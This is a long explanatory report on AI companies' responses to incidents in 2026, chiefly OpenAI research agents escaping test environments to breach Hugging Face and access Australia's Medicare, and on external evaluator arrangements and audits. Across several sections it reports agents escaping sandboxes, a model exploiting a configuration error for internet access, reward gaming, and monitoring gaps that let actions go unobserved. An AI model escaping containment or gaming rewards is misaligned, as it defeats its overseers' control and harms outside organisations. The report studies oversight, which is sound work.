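METR's investigation covered what the agents did and why. It did not cover the agents' earlier behaviour in training, OpenAI's own investigation or OpenAI's planned fixes. The public account of why staff let the June test continue therefore comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes. METR relies on good relations with AI companies and knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators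 in. It says this influenced its judgement calls in drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder. Investigators would mainly examine the "motives" behind a model's misbehaviour and how training produced them. State prosecutors may look into why managers acted as they did. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

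### Pauses and new rules at OpenAI

OpenAI first cut off network access for its research agents. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the breach. It had missed a little-used version from the same model family, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns a higher score for whatever succeeds. Forlini calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. Experts told Forlini's magazine, Fortune, that the computing for OpenAI's investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

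The pauses were temporary, but OpenAI also introduced standing rules. Before July, its automated monitors read the reasoning of most internal coding agents and many training runs, but they did not cover the tests that the agents escaped from. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

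The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This makes pausing the default when staff are in doubt, whereas the test on 27 June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Anthropic applied the same principle when it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections without proof that the model needed them.

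OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it makes the monitors look better than they are, because the company had already used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring methods.

An alert also has to reach someone with the authority to act on it. In late August, OpenAI was therefore still developing rules for its incident plan on which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run, tell affected outsiders or approve a restart. Of OpenAI's reforms, these rules come closest to an accountability procedure, because they establish who makes these decisions before an incident happens.

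OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also found in August that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, which gave it another reason to act. Forlini writes that OpenAI's framework committed it to a pause at that level, but the *Preparedness Framework* itself requires only safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, which a company might achieve without pausing. The evaluation of Astra may well explain part of the pause, but the escalation rules address a weakness that no test of Astra had measured.

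### The safety case proposal

The safety cases that OpenAI called for in September would apply during training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the purpose of a safety case as showing that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, but OpenAI wants this kind of documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This makes sense because OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so a rule about releases would not have covered it.

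A safety case begins with a claim, for example that no agent in a training run will reach the internet unnoticed. Suppose that the imaginary company supports this claim with two test results. Its containment fails in 1 run out of 100, and its monitors miss 1 escape in 20. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape in any one run is:

$$0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$$

That is one run in 2,000. A reviewer then points out that half of the escapes might come from a fault that also disables the monitors. The chance becomes:

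$$0.01 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.05) \approx 0.005$$

The risk is now about one run in 190, roughly ten times higher, although neither safeguard has changed. Without a written argument, an engineer might never have stated the assumption of independence, and reviewers could not have challenged it.

In October, METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

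OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. Their effect on accountability will depend largely on who judges them. If the executives who want to continue a training run can also approve its safety case, the company will have a better record of the decision but the safety case may not stop the run. A law could require someone independent to judge the safety case. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf earlier in September for mandatory national safety requirements.

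### What Anthropic changed, and when

Anthropic found its incidents in transcripts of its own evaluations, which it only began reviewing on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. The earliest incident dated from April. These dates come from a letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives. The office also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

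Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes how the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models in response, and briefly paused its internal ones. It also paused its higher-risk training environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks, for several weeks. Engineers used the time to build a filter that blocks an agent's attempts to leave its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. By the end of August, cyber evaluations and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand.

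Anthropic also wrote rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers should check before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model what is off limits, and run a monitor that can end the evaluation. Anthropic says it follows the same rules. Previously, it had relied largely on the environment being set up correctly and had mostly checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

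The biggest reassignment of staff came before any of this, in April, when Anthropic started moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. It had concluded that its Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its own use of agents had outgrown its controls. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

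Routine checks had also already led Anthropic to discard or delay work. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after staff saw signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems and required each repaired one to pass a new review before models could train on it again.

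Anthropic was learning from its monitoring well before the July disclosures. But this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, which is where the incidents happened. Some faulty environments also stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, while OpenAI addressed a similar problem by setting a time limit.

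Anthropic later admitted that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such misalignment, including a deliberately misconfigured task with no permitted solution. It did not follow OpenAI in pausing work on its most capable models. In mid-August, Anthropic said a pause was unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

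### The Medicare disclosure

The Hugging Face breach is little evidence of whether OpenAI tells its victims promptly, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days before OpenAI discovered its own link to it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day it discovered the link and disclosed the link publicly the next day.

The Australian case is a better test. In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August, reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, and admitted in October that its response had been inadequate.

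The government therefore found out 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did, depending on which day in August OpenAI learned of the access. Any delay in that range would break a 72-hour limit like the one in New York's RAISE Act, which was not yet in force. The delay would fall within California's 15-day limit only if OpenAI found out on 26 August or later. But it is unclear whether access like this counts as a critical safety incident under either law if nobody was hurt. Reports under California's law also go to a state office, so filing one would not by itself alert anyone in Australia.

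On 26 August, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who decides about notifying affected parties. The Australian government learned of the Medicare incident 15 days later, so the promise had not yet led to fast notification.

OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, The Straits Times reports. With so many cases, some delay is understandable because staff have to work out what happened in each. That delay also makes a fixed deadline for notifying victims more useful, because they can't start checking for damage until the company contacts them.

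### Did incidents change more than routine evaluations?

Once senior staff took the news seriously, OpenAI responded to an accident and to a test result at about the same speed. It began stopping the July tests within hours of the alert on 19 July. In August, it announced the partial pause of work on Astra a day after concluding that the model might be Critical. The delay in the Hugging Face case came earlier, in the roughly eight weeks between the late-May sighting and the shutdown.

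The changes after the incidents were broader than those prompted by evaluation results, which were mostly safeguards for one model or one type of danger, such as the protections against biological weapons for Claude Opus 4. After July, OpenAI changed its rules for research in general, including research on models it will never sell, and Anthropic extended its rules to outside testers. The main exception is Anthropic's April overhaul, which followed from routine monitoring but affected every training environment in use.

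Changes that followed evaluations and changes that followed incidents differed less in how long they lasted. In both cases, companies lifted most of the pauses within weeks and kept many of the safeguards. Five months is too short to tell whether the rules that followed the July breach will outlast public attention.

OpenAI's August reforms also failed once, in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days and resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In June, staff had let a test continue after a warning, so the September pause is probably the best public evidence that OpenAI had become quicker to stop, although it was under much heavier scrutiny by then.

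Companies seem to learn more from accidents than from tests, if learning means changing general rules and accepting large costs. OpenAI had several warnings by early July but kept testing. Anthropic could have read its transcripts in May but read them only after a competitor's public failure.

Evaluation and log review uncovered several of the incidents. OpenAI found its agents' activity through a security monitor, and Anthropic found all three of the incidents it reported on 30 July through transcripts. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported another incident from its own testing. METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

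These arguments are compatible. In the earlier worked example, a company could correct more hazards either by finding more of them or by acting on more of those it found. Monitoring and log review mostly helped find hazards. The breach gave executives a reason to order more reviews and act on the results.

A failure that causes no visible harm may get less attention, even when a company reports it. In August, Anthropic disclosed in a scheduled Risk Report that its filters against biological weapons had not run on some traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap affected 133 million chats with contractors and that most press coverage of the Risk Report led with something else.

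Companies can also build tests from past incidents. OpenAI reports that when it improved a model's results on evaluations based on real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use. It also replayed a few internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, and its new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity. The reported improvement in actual use is more encouraging than the replay result, because a safeguard designed after an incident should do well on a replay of that incident.

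### Which reforms were still in force by December 2026?

OpenAI described its safeguards again on 18 November. Anthropic's most detailed account of its reforms dates from 31 August, so the status of those reforms in December is less certain.

| Reform | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: training pauses | Over. Frontier training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI: monitoring of models that use tools | In force in November, and extended to all internal deployments with tools |
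| OpenAI: no live internet access in frontier training | In force in November |
| OpenAI: safety cases | Introduced by November |
| OpenAI: rules on who may stop or restart a run | In development in late August |
| OpenAI: revised Preparedness Framework | In progress in August |
| Anthropic: pause of cyber evaluations | Over by 31 August |
| Anthropic: pause of training environments | Mostly over by 31 August |
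| Anthropic: rules for outside testers | In force on 31 August |
| Anthropic: reassignment of about 150 engineers | Temporary. Most teams had met the criteria to return by early summer |

Much more is public about the status of the technical reforms than about the rules on who may stop a run, and those rules matter most for accountability.

OpenAI now also routinely tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from the training environments, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Before training resumed in October, these agents found ways onto the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. Without these tests, the company might have discovered the weaknesses through another breach.

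Almost everything in the table comes from the companies themselves. In October, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every flaw they found in their pilot review affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

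## Can employees and outside evaluators report bad news?

Outsiders know about the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring only because METR and Redwood were allowed to publish a summary of what they found. An evaluation can't change a company if the people who find a problem can't report it. In the earlier worked example, the company corrected fewer hazards once its testers stopped passing on their less certain findings.

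How a company treats people who report bad news is also the most visible sign of its risk culture. Outsiders can't watch a manager react to a tester's report, but they can sometimes read the contract a departing employee had to sign, or compare the terms companies offer evaluators. This evidence over-represents conflicts, because an employee who reports a problem and sees it fixed quickly has little to tell a journalist.

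### From secret agreements to public petitions

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and said he had given up equity so he could criticise the company. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted him among eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left. In May, Vox reported that departing staff risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to disparage OpenAI. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It dropped the non-disparagement clause and released former employees from the promise. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its agreements with departing staff had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people with safety concerns.

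In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that bar employees from criticising them over risks, and to tolerate open criticism. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for no retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

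OpenAI later published its whistleblowing policy. In July 2025 it was still the only one of seven companies to have done so in full, according to the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. A public policy lets employees check how far it protects them before they report a concern, but it doesn't show whether they trust the channel.

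Many more employees were willing to take a position by autumn 2026. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that this was 8–10% of everyone at the frontier companies. But signing a petition about the whole industry is much easier than reporting that one's own manager has hidden a test result.

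A petition also leaves out anyone who knows about a problem and keeps quiet. An anonymous survey could reach some of these people, and it would show better than a policy or a petition whether staff know about the reporting channels and trust them. Surveys of technical staff are practical. METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers for its May 2026 report on risks from AI agents inside companies, though it asked how they use AI tools at work, not whether they could report a problem.

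### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

A week later, the three gave their own accounts on social media. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quote the posts.

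| Former employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Main technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Mikita Balesni | Helped investigate the Hugging Face breach | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
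| Jasmine Wang | Program manager on the safety team | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it |

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three fired employees allege OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Korbak believes the real reason for his firing was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

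OpenAI denies this. On 9 October, it said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini's magazine that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. A research leader had already told staff in a memo that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

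These accounts can be partly reconciled. Someone whose job is to talk to METR could still share something with it without permission, and a company can enforce a genuine rule against people it already wanted to dismiss. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the rule and know what each person did and how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same. When Forlini wrote, OpenAI had not disclosed the specific reasons. It may have legal grounds for keeping a personnel file private, but outsiders then have no documents to check the two accounts against.

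OpenAI had tolerated very frank opinions from these employees. While still at the company, Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and was glad he could say so. This is slight evidence against the idea that OpenAI punished employees for their opinions alone. But the posts were recent, so the tolerance may not have lasted long. Contact with METR also gives outsiders evidence, which can harm a company more than an employee's opinion can.

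The three also published a four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. They wrote that the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI had good reasons for them, because an employee who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, and may avoid them all. The three asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

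In a post on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that people at OpenAI had not commented publicly on the case. Their silence could reflect fear or sensible caution about a personnel dispute. He also cites the precedent of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says this was a pretext and that he was really fired for raising security concerns with the board.

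The letter also asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to honour its promise to bring in outside safety auditors. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. The three worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. It did not end that work, and in November it announced a new agreement with METR, though on narrower terms than they had hoped.

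### The September pledges

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access (quoted in full in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both training processes and finished models. Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI that day.

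Evaluators had previously worked under much tighter terms. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements, and had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that by 2025 it was giving METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs early versions of its o3 model to test. But when METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss-120b, an openly released model, and made 17 recommendations, it still had to submit its public post to OpenAI for approval.

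Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence for its May 2026 report. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR published, but they had no editorial control over the rest of the report.

The pilot review at OpenAI in July and August went deeper but gave the evaluators less freedom to publish. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and both had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

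*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses part of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right at the time to redact or veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because the reviewers know about it while they write.

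### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic announced its new arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval.

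Anthropic can still require METR to remove information such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may then tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This may be the most important term for a tester with bad news, because she doesn't have to work out whether she is allowed to share it.

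Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can also publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

### What OpenAI offered in November

In an October proposal for assessing alignment, METR said it wanted a broad survey of how a developer's models misbehave, including an analysis of internal incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. Evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

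OpenAI's agreement with METR, announced on 16 November with three others, covers less. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in one training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample versions of the model from different stages of the run, read records of what the model did, and see what the monitors flagged. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The two also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitors but had not settled its scope.

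The other three assessors are Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of what it learns.

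Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in detail, and Apollo has published many of its own terms. The table compares both sets with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned |
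| Access | Broadly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, others only after telling OpenAI | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available |
| Right to publish | No approval needed | Two reports, but claims from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models |
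| Redactions | Narrow categories | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

OpenAI must also approve the Transluce employees who take part, after screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This reporting is useful because it gives OpenAI a reason to refuse only when it can justify doing so. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

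Some of these terms make it harder for staff to bring evaluators bad news. Suppose the tester at the imaginary company is not on the approved list and wants to tell an assessor that her manager moved a finding to an appendix. Under Apollo's terms, the assessor would have to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with her. If he learned of this anyway, he could publish it only if the company formally confirmed it or he established it independently. If the company declined to confirm it, he could tell readers that it had declined and how this limited his conclusions.

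This procedure has some merit because it stops an assessor from publishing office gossip as fact. But it is also likely to show the company which employees want to talk. Those with the most damaging information would probably worry about this most, especially so soon after the October dismissals.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, adds that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack, its staff messaging tool. She argues in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Korbak responded on X that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access, and not if the company just hires them for a specific job. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to walk back quietly.

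OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. The four agreements do give outsiders access to material that few of them have seen before, such as records of unreleased models in training.

The narrow subject matter is a bigger problem for accountability than the missing Slack account. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on his blog thezvi, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such a check was the first task in the pledge Altman agreed to match. Without it, an assessor could find that a test is excellent but not learn whether any executive read its result before a launch. Transluce's follow-up, which the two organisations intend to run for about eight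 weeks in early 2027, should come closer to checking this, because OpenAI plans to share information on how test results inform release decisions.

Bad news should at least reach OpenAI's board. Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee its complete, unredacted findings and can take disputes over access directly to the committee. The directors may therefore learn things about internal models that the public doesn't, but this doesn't ensure that they will act on them.

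### Payment and independence

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot; OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and a temporary workspace. METR also takes no payment for its assessments, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. OpenAI's stated policy, however, is to compensate assessors with funding or subsidised computing and never to tie payment to whether the results are positive, according to a summary by Stan Ventures.

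An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. Goodfire is an unusual case because The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but a team that writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers is not much of a check on OpenAI.

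In the harshest critique of METR's role at Anthropic, Gyges argues that METR is too close to the company and too small, and that its only authority is what Anthropic grants and can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

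He is right about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, but a bank can't end its inspection by withdrawing an invitation. The argument about social ties is weaker when METR publishes evidence that others can check than when readers have to rely on METR's judgement, for example about whether a redaction mattered. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company's published protocols for assessors include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

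METR's small size could limit it more than friendship does. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The Hugging Face investigation supports his view. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would each have had to read about eight messages or files a minute to get through more than 70,000. They relied heavily on AI agents instead, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and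 repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Ajeya Cotra would prioritise publication over auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies rarely make structured safety claims that an auditor could verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. If she is right, an auditor's verdict is worth less than the evidence behind it, because other researchers can use published evidence to work out what a good standard would be. That would make Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models more serious, since those models may be the most capable a company has.

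### How much secrecy does security require?

Companies have good reasons to limit what information evaluators can keep. Evaluators could pass trade secrets to a rival, and thieves could attack an evaluator's systems to reach a company's. METR (2026) describes guarding against these risks with security tests and audits at least once a year, regular reviews of who has access to what, and automatic escalation of any security alert that stays unresolved for 12 hours.

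Outside testing can also cause incidents. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its testing partners had found cases of a model going beyond the intended limits of a cyber test. Testers often use models with weakened safeguards to see what the models can do, so a mistake in an outsider's test environment can do real damage. Having evaluators work inside the company's own environment removes part of that risk.

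These concerns justify company laptops, background checks and redactions of model architecture. They also support delaying publication of weaknesses that attackers could use. In its September principles for assessors, OpenAI asked for time to fix what they find (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly give software companies such a delay, and it does little harm if it has a fixed end.

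Security is a weaker reason for limiting assessors to an approved list of employees. An assessor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and works on a company laptop can hear about a hidden test result without learning how to copy the model. With the list, staff do know whom they may talk to, which is part of what the three former employees had asked for. A rule letting any employee discuss anything about safety with an assessor, except a short list of secrets, would be as clear and much less restrictive.

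Anthropic faces similar threats from rivals and thieves, but it still gave METR broader access and encouraged staff to talk. If that arrangement runs for a year without a serious leak, OpenAI will find it harder to defend its tighter terms on security grounds. A leak would strengthen OpenAI's case and could lead Anthropic to restrict its own terms.

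## What happened when other organisations audited or reviewed their AI systems?

The new arrangements with outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI date only from autumn 2026, so their effects aren't yet known. Researchers have had years to study audits of more ordinary AI products, such as software that analyses faces or ranks job applicants. The main risk with these products is unfair treatment of particular groups, and most of the companies involved don't build frontier models, but the evidence depends less on what companies choose to disclose. In one case outsiders ran the same test before and after an audit, and in another they counted how many employers had published what a law required.

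### Face analysis before and after a public audit

In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three services, sold by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, that guess from a photo whether a person is a man or a woman. Some of the photo collections in common use at the time had very few dark-skinned faces (about 5% in one case), so a good average score on them could hide bad results for some people. Buolamwini and Gebru instead used portraits of members of parliament, of whom about 45% were women and 46% had darker skin. All three services did worst on darker-skinned women. The study, Gender Shades, named the companies in February 2018, about seven weeks after they had received the results.

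*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) describes a second round of tests in August 2018, which added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that Gender Shades had not covered. In the table, the gap is the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the group that a service handled worst and the group it handled best.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
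|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions of their systems within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named in the audit, performed about as badly in 2018 as the other three had in 2017.

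This is the clearest measured effect of any AI audit described here, although Amazon and Kairos are not a proper control group. They were not tested in 2017, so their improvement without an audit is unknown. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence that the audit caused the change.

Several features of the audit probably helped. It named three competitors at once, so each had a reason to fix its product before the others did. The companies also had time to prepare a response before publication. The fixes reduced overall errors as well as the gap, which made the products better for customers.

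### Why a better product doesn't show a changed culture

Raji and Buolamwini's figures show that three companies each improved one product on one task. If the audit had also changed how their staff look for risks, one would expect improvements on tasks that nobody had publicly tested.

There is some evidence against this. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon and Microsoft, both by then the subject of public audits of gender classification, had their smallest disparities between groups on that task. The researchers conclude that outside audits may only give companies a reason to fix the tasks that auditors publicly test. Similarly, when NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019, it found large differences in a related task, checking whether two photos show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American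 faces than for white ones. (NIST tested most of the industry, so this result says little about the three named companies in particular.)

IBM's response also shows how a company can fix a problem without becoming more careful in general. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but the rate was 16.97% in the 2018 retest, largely because IBM counted only the guesses that its software made with at least 99% confidence. To reduce the bias that auditors had pointed out, IBM then built a more diverse collection of faces. It used photos from the website Flickr whose subjects had no chance to consent, a problem the auditors had not asked about.

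Microsoft also announced an internal committee on AI ethics in March 2018, and IBM published a set of principles in May. It is unclear whether either company would have done so without the audit. In June 2020, Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales of face recognition to US police, and IBM left the face recognition market. These were much bigger decisions than a software update, but they came during nationwide protests over racial equity, which are a more obvious cause than an audit from two years earlier.

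Outside researchers and Twitter's own staff both confirmed that the software that cropped photos for users' timelines was more likely to focus on white faces. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that after an audit, Twitter acknowledged the problem and stopped using the software for most previews, which went further than updating it. But the paper presents this case as an example of auditing done right, and most AI audits are internal, so the public rarely hears about those that led to nothing.

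### What staff inside companies reported

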